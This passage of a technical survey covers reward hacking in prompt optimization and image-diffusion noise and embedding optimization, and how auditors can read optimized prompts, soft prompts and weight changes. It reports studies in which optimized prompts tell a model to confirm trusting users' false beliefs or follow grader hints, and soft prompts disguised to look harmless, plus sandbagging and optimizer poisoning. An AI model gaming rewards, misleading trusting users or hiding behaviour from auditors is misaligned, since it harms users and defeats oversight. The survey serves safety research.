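Stopping early is another option, but it requires independent evidence of quality. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the number of samples finds the hacking threshold from a set of answers whose true rewards are known. A prompt search would need something similar, because the score it optimizes can keep rising after quality starts to fall.

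### Why a cap on edits is not a cap on behaviour

Weight training uses a KL penalty to limit change, while prompt optimizers more often limit the number of edits or added examples. Wahi's system, for instance, rejected any revision with more than two edits or more than one new example. Both limits discourage drastic changes, but only the KL penalty directly penalizes the quantity in Wahi's bound.

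If adding the words "Always say IDK" makes a model say "IDK" to 99% of questions instead of 10%, the KL divergence is about 2.2, treating all answers as one outcome. That is already too large for the bound to guarantee anything. An edit can also replace a large block of text, and a cap on each round doesn't stop small edits from accumulating across rounds.

The caps didn't prevent harmful revisions in Wahi's system. Six revisions passed the automatic checks and a language model's review of the text, but then lowered the test results. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught all six by rerunning the tests and restored the earlier prompts.

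Singhal and colleagues tried a softer limit by telling PrefPO to make only minimal changes. The share of prompts labelled as hacks fell from 37.2% to 31%, but the share that passed every check in all 20 runs also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%.

Applying a KL penalty to a prompt requires the model's output probabilities. Many closed models don't provide these, so the developer may have to estimate the change in outputs from sampled answers to a fixed set of questions. The penalty may also have little effect. Liu and colleagues tried five penalty strengths on three of their historical settings, and average recall of the loopholes stayed between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.70 without a penalty. Making the model's sampling less random worked better, but only reduced recall to 0.57.

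Testing behaviour after every revision is the more dependable check, and it uses most of the tokens. In one round of Wahi's optimization on 100 cases, running the tests took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures, rewriting the prompt and reviewing the revision took about 15,000 in total.

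## Negative embeddings and optimized noise in image generators

Researchers have optimized both the weights and several inputs of image generators against the same few rewards, which makes these models useful for comparing reward hacking through different inputs. Gradients can also flow from the reward back through the image to the input, which they can't do through discrete text.

### From noise to an image

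Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model from 2022. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. In training, the program adds random noise to a real image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and an embedding of the caption. Generation runs this in reverse:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, c.
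2. The program fills a grid with random numbers from a normal distribution. This is the starting noise.
3. The network predicts how much of the current grid is noise.
4. The program removes part of the predicted noise. Some versions also add a little fresh noise.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, 25 to 100 times in the experiments below.

(Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.)

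In step 3 the network actually makes two predictions, and the program combines them:

prediction = e(n) + w(e(c) − e(n))

Here e(c) is the noise predicted with the prompt, and e(n) is the noise predicted with an empty prompt or a negative one, such as "low resolution, distorted". The strength w is usually well above 1, so the program moves past e(c), away from e(n). This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

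The formula gives n a lot of influence. At w = 7.5, a common setting, the combined prediction is 7.5e(c) − 6.5e(n). If e(c) is 0.4 and e(n) is 0.2 at some point in the grid, the prediction there is 1.7. Raising e(n) by 0.1 lowers it by 0.65, to 1.05.

A developer can optimize c, n or the noise without changing the model's weights. They can also optimize w, and *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) trains a small network to set it, optionally using a reward.

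### ReNeg: learning what to steer away from

People usually write negative prompts by trial and error. *ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns the negative embedding by gradient descent instead. Training starts from the embedding of an empty prompt and runs for 4,000 steps on 10,000 prompts.

In each optimization step, the program generates images with guidance and stops at a random point in the last ten of 30 denoising steps. It then estimates the finished image in one jump by subtracting all the noise the network predicts. HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images, scores the estimate, and the optimizer adjusts n to raise the score. The gradient passes only through the final jump. Stopping much earlier wouldn't work, because the estimates would be so poor that they would all get similarly low scores.

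This produces one global embedding for all prompts. An optional second stage adapts it to a single prompt with up to ten more steps, stopping early if the reward fails to improve three times in a row.

The table compares ReNeg with other changes to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The HPSv2.1 scores are averages over four image styles. The scores from PickScore and an aesthetic predictor are for images from a separate set of prompts. PickScore, like HPSv2.1, is a model of human preferences.

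| Method | What it changes | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | nothing | 25.2 | 18.40 | 5.23 |
| Handwritten negative prompt | n | 26.8 | 19.14 | 5.26 |
| Diffusion-DPO | weights | 26.7 | 19.48 | 5.26 |
| ReFL | weights | 28.3 | 18.17 | 5.48 |
| TextCraftor | text encoder's weights | 29.9 | 19.17 | 5.90 |
| ReNeg, global | n | 31.1 | 19.90 | 5.45 |
| ReNeg, per image | n | 31.9 | 19.97 | 5.50 |

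ReNeg was trained to raise HPSv2.1, so its lead on that score is weak evidence of better images. The other two scores are more informative. ReNeg beat all three fine-tuning methods on PickScore but did worse than TextCraftor on the aesthetic score.

A learned negative embedding can work in any generator that uses the same text encoder. When Li and colleagues added theirs to ControlNet, which generates images from a pose as well as a prompt, HPSv2.1 rose from 26.8 to 30.8 and the aesthetic score from 5.54 to 5.95. PickScore barely changed, from 19.49 to 19.52, so part of what transferred may have been a tendency to raise HPSv2.1 scores without improving the images. On ZeroScope, a video generator, the embedding raised aesthetic quality from 49.9 to 58.7 but made motion slightly less smooth and slightly increased flicker.

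Later work also adapts image generators without changing their weights. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites ReNeg. A 2025 method, discussed below, optimizes the empty-prompt embedding separately for every image.

### Optimizing the noise

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats the frozen generator as a function M that turns noise z into an image, and uses gradient ascent to maximize the reward r(M(z)). The method, DNO, optimizes both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each step. Unlike ReNeg, it doesn't produce a reusable input, so the optimization must be repeated for every image.

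One experiment, designed to provoke reward hacking, combined the prompt "black duck" with a reward for brightness, the average value of the pixels. After 50 gradient steps, the duck was white.

They attribute this to noise that would almost never occur by chance. All-zero noise is an extreme example. Zero is the most likely value for each number, but thousands of random numbers are almost never all close to zero. The network learned from ordinary random noise, so it can make large errors on such an input and produce an image it would not normally produce for that prompt.

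Their remedy is to penalize improbable noise. The program cuts the noise into short pieces, checks whether their average and correlations are plausible for random numbers, and repeats the check after random shuffles. In examples with almost the same reward, the animal's colour matched the prompt more often when the optimizer used the penalty. The penalty made less difference with rewards based on human preferences, which conflict less directly with the prompt.

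DNO keeps the weights frozen, yet it scored nearly as high on the aesthetic predictor as the better of two fine-tuning methods. It raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 5.37 to 8.59 in about five minutes per image. AlignProp, which fine-tunes the weights using the reward's gradient, reached 8.94 after about 12 hours of training. DDPO, which fine-tunes them with reinforcement learning, reached 7.18 after about 56 hours. DNO could make about 144 images in the time AlignProp needs for training, so AlignProp takes less time overall for anyone who wants many more images than that.

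These results count against the argument that a frozen model is safer because an input can't change its behavior much. Compared with most evidence from language models, they better fit the opposing argument that unfamiliar inputs lead to outputs the scorer can't evaluate.

### MIRA: limiting the change in the image

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that limits on the noise can't reliably prevent this, because two almost identical noise inputs can lead to very different images. Their proof uses a toy generator in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds random noise with variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points a distance Δ apart is about

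(θ² − 1)Δ² / 2σ²

With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this is 0.04 for θ = 3 but 4.5 for θ = 30.

The proof shows that no single limit on distance is safe for every generator. A limit can still work for a particular frozen generator, because θ is fixed and a small enough Δ keeps the outputs close. The proof doesn't directly apply to the penalty in DNO, which requires the noise to look random but doesn't limit how far it moves. The more convincing evidence is an example from Stable Diffusion, in which tiny changes to the starting noise led to markedly different images for the same prompt.

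MIRA therefore penalizes change in the distribution of images. It maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence between the images that the optimized and original noise produce. This divergence is too hard to compute for images, so MIRA estimates it from the network's outputs at each denoising step. The estimate compares only the squared lengths of two sets of vectors, so it misses changes in direction alone. Zhai and colleagues do not establish how closely it follows the true divergence.

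The experiment compared noise optimization with three ways of fine-tuning the weights, all aimed at the aesthetic score. The prompts asked for pictures of 45 animals. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the result to the unmodified model's image.

| Method | What it changes | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
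| DDPO | weights | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| Diffusion-DPO | weights | 5.93 | 25.3 | 49% |
| D3PO | weights | 6.03 | 23.3 | 53% |
| DNO | noise | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | noise | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO got by far the highest score and the worst images. One of its pictures for the prompt "fly" no longer showed a fly. But the fine-tuned models had not been optimized nearly as far. DDPO reached only 5.62 here, compared with 7.18 in Tang and colleagues' experiment, so the table doesn't show that training the weights degrades images less at an equal score.

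MIRA's images were the best partly because it optimized so little. The unmodified model scores 5.37, so MIRA gained 0.28 points and DNO gained 3.68. The comparison doesn't include a DNO run stopped at MIRA's score, which might have done just as well. GPT-4o's instructions to avoid overly vivid and saturated images also favoured restraint.

The brightness and darkness rewards provide better evidence for MIRA. MIRA kept roughly 85% of DNO's gain on both, and GPT-4o still preferred its images 78% of the time for brightness and 64% for darkness. In a study, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time for the aesthetic reward, but only 56% of the time on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with HPSv2 as the reward.

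### Optimizing the empty-prompt embedding

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, return to optimizing the null-text embedding n. They argue that noise has no structure related to meaning, so an optimizer can raise the reward with meaningless patterns. A text encoder's embeddings are organized by meaning, so changes to n should produce sensible changes in the image.

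Their method, Null-TTA, works on one image at a time. At each denoising step, it does the following:

1. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one and score it.
2. Adjust n by gradient ascent to raise the score, with two penalties. One limits the change in the guided noise prediction, and the other limits the distance between n and the original empty-prompt embedding.
3. Draw three candidates for the next, slightly less noisy image, and keep the one with the highest estimated score.

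As denoising proceeds, the estimates of the finished image become more reliable, so the program takes more gradient steps and weakens the penalties.

The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward. The optimization did not use the other three scores. DAS generates several candidates in parallel and favours those with higher rewards.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
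|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

Null-TTA raised PickScore more than DNO did and also did better on all three held-out scores, so harder optimization can't explain DNO's lower aesthetic score. In a blind test with 16 people, Null-TTA's image came first 42% of the time, DNO's 31% and DAS's 27%. However, two of the held-out scores, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, are not fully independent of PickScore. All three are built on CLIP, a network that compares images with text, and may share some of its errors.

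The explanation is less well supported than the result, because Null-TTA differs from DNO in its penalties and search as well as in the input it optimizes, and Kim and colleagues did not test DNO with the same penalties and search. Their ablations suggest that the penalties matter a great deal. With HPSv2 as the reward, the default settings raised the held-out ImageReward from the unmodified model's 0.33 to 0.74. When they made the penalty on distance from the original embedding five times weaker, ImageReward fell to 0.30, while HPSv2 stayed almost as high. The search matters less, since ImageReward still reached 0.59 without it.

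A reward for small JPEG files also led to hacking. Null-TTA reduced the average file from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89. DNO compressed the images slightly more, to 30 kilobytes, and ImageReward fell to −1.54. Optimizing the embedding did less damage than optimizing the noise, but it still made the images worse.

ReNeg provides another reason for doubt. When Li and colleagues used their learned negative embedding as an ordinary prompt, the images had muted colours and no clear content. The text encoder organizes the embeddings of real text by meaning, but gradient descent can reach vectors that no text produces. Optimizing an embedding seems less likely to produce a meaningless exploit than optimizing the noise directly, provided that a penalty keeps the embedding near those of real text.

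### Fine-tuning the weights on the same rewards

Training a generator's weights on these rewards often reduces the variety of its images. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned SDXL on PickScore by backpropagating the reward's gradient into the weights. When prompted for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, the tuned model produced nearly the same pose and background every time. They also report that such training commonly causes oversaturated textures, and they found a severe loss of variety even with LoRA.

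They prove that maximizing the objective leads to this collapse. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so the model gets the highest average reward by always producing the highest-scoring image for each prompt. The proof applies even to a perfectly accurate reward, so collapse is a separate problem from exploiting the scorer's errors, although they call both reward hacking.

A KL penalty helps, but its strength is hard to choose. SDXL produced good images with a strength of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. Jena and colleagues needed 32 GPU-hours of training for each setting they tried. They got a better trade-off without retraining by using the original model for the early denoising steps and gradually switching to the tuned one. The early steps settle the overall composition, so the original model preserves variety,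 and the tuned model then improves the details.

Optimizing the noise is less prone to this kind of collapse because each image starts from different noise. In one of Tang and colleagues' toy examples, the optimized outputs spread over many separate peaks of the reward. A global negative embedding acts on every image, so it could reduce variety, but ReNeg's scores don't measure variety.

Weight training can also raise the score it is trained on while lowering others. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several existing methods. AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2. ReFL raised both, HPSv2.1 to 35.0 and PickScore to 22.0, though it had lowered PickScore in Li and colleagues' comparison. So the training method and its settings can matter as much as the decision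 to change the weights.

Kim and Sim attribute the problem to sharp peaks in the reward, where a tiny change to an image greatly raises its score. To address this, they train on approximately the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of each image, and perturb the weights in a similar way. With this method, AlignProp reached 32.0 on HPSv2.1 and 21.5 on PickScore. Altering the images doesn't involve the weights, so it should also work when optimizing noise or embeddings.

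Researchers were still studying collapse in late 2026. *GuidanceNFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning guided diffusion models with rewards, cites another 2026 paper on how to repair collapse.

### What carries over to language models

Language models have no starting noise to optimize; their randomness comes from sampling each token. The nearest equivalent to DNO is best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among answers the model produces. The white duck is therefore poor evidence of how much reward hacking an optimized text prompt could cause.

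Negative embeddings are more relevant than optimized noise because, like soft prompts, they can drift away from the embeddings of real text. Penalizing that distance is worth trying for soft prompts too. ReNeg is a closer analogy than Null-TTA, which optimizes a new embedding for every image, because developers usually want one soft prompt for many questions. Developers could also apply the guidance formula to a language model's token scores by running the model once with the wanted prompt and once with an unwanted one.

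Soft prompts don't transfer between language models as easily as negative embeddings transfer between image generators. A negative embedding replaces the output of a text encoder, which several image generators can share. A soft prompt is fed directly into one language model, and another model's input layer may have a different width, or the same numbers may have a different meaning there.

MIRA's main idea applies to both image generators and language models, since limiting how far the noise moves and capping prompt edits both control changes in the output only indirectly. It is easier to apply to language models because the KL divergence can be measured from their token probabilities, without the rough approximation that MIRA needs for images.

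## What an auditor can read: text prompts, learned vectors and weights

To learn what an optimizer did to a model, an auditor can test the model or examine the artifact the optimizer produced: a text, a set of vectors or new weights. An artifact is legible to the extent that a person can tell from reading it what behaviour it will cause. Tests cover only the questions an auditor thinks to ask, so a legible artifact could reveal behaviour that the tests miss.

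Text prompts seem easier for an auditor to read than learned vectors or weights. When GEPA adapts a frozen model, it changes only the prompt, so any change in behaviour must come from the prompt. But a prompt can cause a behaviour without mentioning it, and the advantage of text for an auditor depends on how often that happens.

### Optimized prompts and chains of thought

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, updated June 2026) tests this with its three exploitable rewards for: following hints to wrong answers, agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users, and criticizing a chain of words without admitting its flaws. In the second task, notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI advice blindly or checks it.

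Across a range of hacking rates, the study checked whether GEPA's optimized prompt described the hack and whether a model trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack in a "significant majority" of cases. On all three tasks, trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought.

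One prompt for the second task sets out the whole procedure. The model is to look through the notes for signs that the user consults professionals or cross-checks facts, and to treat such a user's suspicion as a delusion. If the user follows advice "as-is", the model is to confirm the suspicion and support it with phrases like "security reports". Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, but very rarely that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

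Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, which put chains of thought at a disadvantage. Hacking a programming task usually takes planning, which tends to show up in the reasoning, so the prompt's advantage would presumably be smaller there. On any task, though, an auditor can read the single prompt before the model is deployed, whereas reasoning appears one answer at a time and may reveal nothing about rare cases until they occur.

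Reading optimized prompts has also exposed an unplanned strategy. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could query a channel for information they couldn't observe. GEPA's prompts for two Qwen models contained rules for predicting that information from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without the channel. Neither the agents nor the optimizer had seen the labels that the rules predicted. Because the rules were written in the prompts, the researchers could test how much the prompts depended on them by running the same prompts on tasks where the link between feature and label was removed or reversed.

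### Deleting the hack

If a prompt describes a hack, a developer can delete the description and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization, and it generally lowered the flawed reward, raised the true reward and made the model hack less. In the example above, the sanitized prompt no longer sorts users by how trusting they are. It keeps the instructions to say that there is no scientific evidence, to cite stress and fatigue, and to make recommendations such as seeking therapy.

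An auditor can also delete a passage from the prompt to test whether it contributes to hacking. If the model then hacks less, the passage was at least part of the cause. The same test doesn't work on a chain of thought, because deleting an admission from the reasoning doesn't change the weights that produced the hack.

A language model did the deleting in the experiments, but a person could reasonably do it by hand, since each optimization run yields a single prompt. Long prompts can make this harder. Distyl, the company behind PrefPO, reports that on some tasks, prompts from TextGrad grew to roughly 10,000 characters and over 34% of the content in prompts from another optimizer, MIPROv2, was repetitive. Biddulph and Carroll's method automatically removes whatever doesn't contribute to the reward, which leaves less to read.

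A developer who intends to train the weights can run a prompt search first to find faults in the reward. A prompt that recommends following hints shows that the training questions contain hints, which the developer can then remove. The prompts also revealed parts of the reward that weren't faults. In the second task, they often recommended referring sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a rule that rewarded the model for suggesting that these users talk to a human.

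Reading the prompt might also catch sabotage. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) considers attackers who corrupt the queries or feedback that a prompt optimizer learns from. Earlier safety research had studied this threat mainly in the training of model weights.

### What an optimized prompt leaves out

Adding an instruction for something the model already does doesn't improve a prompt, so optimization has no need to add one. In an early version of the word-chain task, the user's message asked for an assessment "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimization. It was already getting the benefit of the hack, so the optimized prompt didn't need to mention it. The researchers had to ask for as many objections to each link as possible before there was anything for optimization to add. An optimized prompt therefore records how the model's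 behaviour changed, and a prompt with no sign of a hack doesn't show that the model is free of it. The same is true of a soft prompt or a weight update.

In a few cases, sanitization removed the main description of the hack but only reduced hacking, because other phrases still encouraged it. One prompt for the hint task called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When the hint took the form of a fake script that seemed to check for a particular answer, this phrase made the model copy that answer more often. In the task with trusting users, a style rule recommending jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model endorse false beliefs with pseudoscience. Worked examples of the hack can also encourage it, even without any explanation. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice most such phrases. That seems plausible for the jargon,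 but less so for the "logic engine" description.

The optimized prompts also earned less reward than reinforcement learning on two of the three tasks, and an auditor who relies on the prompts won't see what produced the difference. Seeing the trained model's answers helped GEPA even without the model's chain of thought, so a prompt can partly explain what another model learned in its weights.

### Readable text with unpredictable effects

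An auditor may not be able to predict what a model will do even from a complete and readable prompt. The clearest example comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who reversed GEPA's objective and found trivia that cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. The optimizer worked on problems from 2022 to 2024. It could add information such as trivia, but the prompt still had to contain everything needed for the task and couldn't contradict it. The team tested the final prompt five times on each of the 30 problems from 2025.

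The original prompt and the harmful one both ask for the answer at the end of the response, in a fixed format with a placeholder for the answer. This instruction is the last sentence of the original prompt, but the harmful one has trivia before and after it. GPT-5 mini usually copied the placeholder, so much of the drop may reflect missing answers rather than worse mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of irrelevant details and a strict format, since the format alone did not cause it.

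An auditor would notice that the trivia had no purpose and might delete it, but hardly anyone would have predicted its effect from reading it. This search was designed to find harm, and a search for higher scores would have discarded such a prompt. But a search for higher scores can also keep text for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In the experiment with a model that asks questions, padding the original prompt with meaningless text worked as well as the optimized wording.

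Wahi reasonably argues that reading a prompt makes it easy to spot copied examples, instructions to use outside tools and changes to the required output format, but helps much less in predicting how an instruction will interact with different inputs. All six harmful revisions in Wahi's own system had passed a review of their text.

Even when a prompt is easy to read, it can be hard to tell how the optimizer arrived at it. *Reflection in the Dark*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, criticizes GEPA for not labelling the reasons for its edits, which makes it hard to see where a search went wrong. When GEPA started from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The paper's alternative guesses the cause of a failure and rewrites the prompt in separate steps, and it labels each guess.

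### The nearest words to a soft prompt

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues tried this in 2021 and found that individual tokens were often related to the task, but the string as a whole was largely uninterpretable.

This reading can also be actively misleading, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts to do one task while their nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text t. The optimizer minimized

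loss(P) + γ · ‖P − E(t)‖² / L

where P is the soft prompt, E(t) holds the embeddings of the chosen text and L is its length in tokens. The first term is low when the model does the task well, and the second is low when every vector stays near its assigned token. The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, five classification tasks and 62 texts. About half of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences.

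With γ at 0.01, the soft prompts lost little accuracy. On the task of judging whether film reviews were positive, accuracy averaged 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for prompts trained without the second term, and the nearest tokens overlapped 98% with the chosen text. The worst result was on classifying questions, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and the overlap was 86%.

A whole region of vectors rounds to the same token, so rounding discards a vector's exact position. Each vector in this model has 1,280 entries, which leaves a lot of room in that region for a solution. Solutions were easier to find with larger models and longer prompts, and the search mostly failed when the prompt had only four vectors.

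Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to pass off a malicious soft prompt as a harmless instruction. They built their misleading prompts on purpose, and ordinary training usually wouldn't produce one whose nearest tokens form a fluent false description. But an auditor who receives a soft prompt from someone else can't tell from its nearest tokens whether it was built to mislead.

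### Asking the model for a translation

A model that can act on a soft prompt may also be able to describe it in words. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduced InSPEcT, which uses a second prompt containing several task descriptions followed by placeholders. InSPEcT copies the soft prompt's activations into the placeholders, and the model continues the text. For a soft prompt that separated opinions from facts, Llama 2 wrote "subjective opinion or objective fact?"

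The result depends heavily on which layer the activations come from and which layer receives them. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, counted 1,024 pairs of layers for Llama 3.1 8B and found that most produced nonsense. Instead, they built a translator by fine-tuning a copy of the same model with LoRA. It reads a soft prompt of 20 vectors and writes out instructions for the prompt's task. They trained it on 539 tasks and tested it on others.

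To check that the translations were more than plausible guesses, they used each one as a prompt in place of the original vectors. The score was the overlap between the model's output and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and translations 0.22, or 32% as much. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%. (For each task, the team generated ten translations and chose the one that did best on the training examples.)

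The 32% understates how well the translator works. The instructions people had written for these tasks scored only a little higher than the translations, and a quarter of the translations matched or beat them. Most of the gap is therefore between the soft prompt and any short description of the task, which evidently leaves out a good deal that the soft prompt contains, perhaps including the exact form of the expected answers.

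The translator leaves out information that may be important to an auditor. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, because its training examples contained only task descriptions. If a soft prompt for summarizing product reviews also made the model favour one brand, this training would not have taught the translator to mention the brand. It would have taught it to describe the summarizing task, which the auditor already knew about. The translator also makes fluent errors, such as describing a soft prompt for grading sentiment on a five-point scale as one for sorting invitations, requests to retweet and other information.

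Asking the model what its soft prompt means is less reliable still. In the object-detection experiments of *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the model usually described the learned vectors as the blank space their training had started from. When it was also given an image, it listed detected objects instead of explaining the vectors. The researchers had more success when they had the model describe the objects with the soft prompt in place, then summarized these richer descriptions into a text prompt. Compared with the same procedure without the soft prompt, this added 4.1 points on aerial images and 2.6 on documents, but it made no difference or lowered the score where the model could already describe the objects well.

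*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds one new word to a frozen model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, using examples of a concept. When the concept was short answers, the examples averaged 90 words, while the model normally wrote 787. After training, a developer can ask the model what the new word means, as with any other word.

### Checking a translation against the data

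A translation is more trustworthy if there is evidence for it beyond its fluency. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) score each candidate translation by how well it explains a set of training data. They study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that show no visible sign of it. For example, if a model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, another copy fine-tuned on those numbers may start to name cats as its favourite animal.

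If a prompt s* produced the data, then the average loss of the frozen model with some other prompt s is

loss(s) = H + E[KL(p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s))]

H is the randomness of the outputs under s*, which doesn't depend on s. The KL term is zero when the two prompts give the same output probabilities and positive otherwise. The original prompt therefore has the lowest possible loss, and Hu and colleagues prove that under mild conditions no other prompt ties with it. A perfect search would recover it. Their method, SALVE, gets close by going through a soft prompt:

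1. Train a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the data, placed where the system message would be.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system message, and sample possible first sentences.
3. Try each sentence as a real system message, measure the loss on 256 training examples, and keep the best four.
4. Sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four, and repeat the scoring for up to 12 rounds. Return the text with the lowest loss.

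The team ran this five times for each of four animals with Qwen2.5 7B. The recovered text included the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Its average loss was 0.437, about three-quarters of the way from the empty prompt's 0.523 to the original's 0.410. With an earlier method that also has the model read out its soft prompt, the text included the animal in seven runs.

None of the methods that searched directly over text produced a prompt that named it. GPT-5.4 mini read examples of the data and proposed sensible but generic prompts. Searches over individual tokens often lowered the loss, but the prompts they found were strings such as "fungal NK Willow school". An auditor would have learned more from a soft prompt with a good translator than from an optimized prompt made of real tokens.

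This was a favourable test, because the trait came from a prompt that described it exactly in text. When the team used a steering vector to give the first model its preference, SALVE named the animal much less often. In about a third of those runs, it had a candidate text that named the animal but did not select it, in some cases perhaps because a more generic text fitted the data better. SALVE's translations can also contain made-up details. One translation, recovered from data that makes models sycophantic, contains a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being judgmental about carbs.

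### Reading a weight change

Nobody can read a LoRA file directly, but an auditor who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can compare them. The usual way is to run both on the same text x and subtract the activations at some layer:

Δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x)

Hu and colleagues cite several attempts from 2026 to read weight changes. Minder and colleagues found that subliminal learning, which is invisible in the training data, shows up clearly in these changes. Two other groups trained a shared "introspection adapter", an add-on that lets fine-tuned models describe how training changed them.

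*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) aims to describe activation differences in words. It builds on a model that receives an activation vector and writes two or three short snippets describing it. Training such a model doesn't require labelled vectors, because the developer can judge a description by how well a second network reconstructs the vector from it. InSPEcT's descriptions lack this check on accuracy.

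Talaei and colleagues, also cited by Hu's team, first train an attention cache, in effect a prefix, to reproduce the behaviour of the fine-tuned model. They found that the original model with this cache was easier to audit than the fine-tuned one. Showing GEPA the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning follows the same idea, with text in place of the cache. In both cases, the auditor sees only the behaviour that the cache or text reproduces.

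Weight changes are thus less hard to interpret than is often assumed, at least for an auditor who has the weights from both before and after training. Owners of closed models rarely share either set. Most of this work is also on narrow training, where one trait accounts for much of the change. Broad training on many kinds of data mixes many changes together, so a harmful one should be harder to pick out.

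### Counting learned vectors

An auditor can also use soft prompts without reading them. To measure how close a model is to some behaviour, the auditor can train soft prompts of increasing length to bring it out and record the length of the shortest one that works. Making a small model repeat one token may take a single vector, while playing chess or finding a path through a maze can take many more. If the required length falls from one version of a model to the next, the behaviour has become easier to bring out.

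Optimizing a soft prompt to produce a behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent is a demanding test of that training. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, so if no soft prompt of a given length produces the behaviour, no text of that length in the same position can either. This method also makes it hard for a model to hide an ability by doing badly on ordinary tests, because the optimizer follows gradients through the model's own computations.

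The count is hard to interpret, though. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 15. One learned vector therefore has the nominal capacity of more than 4,000 tokens of text, and a user who can only type might still be unable to produce a behaviour that takes one vector.

A short soft prompt may also have taught the model the behaviour instead of bringing out something it could already do, as one did with Genewein and colleagues' untrained transformer. Repeating the search on a copy of the model with random weights would help rule this out.

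A failed search is also weak evidence, because longer soft prompts can be harder to train, as Chen and colleagues' work on defending against prompt injection suggested. An evaluator should try several lengths and starting points before concluding that a behaviour cannot be elicited.

### Ranking the artifacts

For an auditor with full access, the evidence supports roughly this order, from most to least legible:

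| Artifact | What the auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | read it, delete passages and test again | innocuous text can have large effects |
| Soft prompt | have the model translate it and test the translation | translations leave things out or invent them |
| Weight update | compare activations before and after | needs both models, and works best on narrow training |
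| Prompt found token by token | test it | usually gibberish |

The last row is the most surprising, since such a prompt is made entirely of real tokens. The order of the middle two rows is also uncertain, because a narrow weight change can leave clear traces in the activations, and an attacker can disguise a soft prompt so that its nearest tokens look harmless. For a soft prompt of unknown origin, comparing the model's activations with and without it may be safer than translating it.

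The ranking doesn't apply to behaviour the model had before the optimizer started, since none of these artifacts would record it. It also combines results from different models and different hidden behaviours. A direct test would instil the same behaviour in each of the four ways and give auditors equal time to find it.

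## Undoing the change: removal, rollback and who can do it

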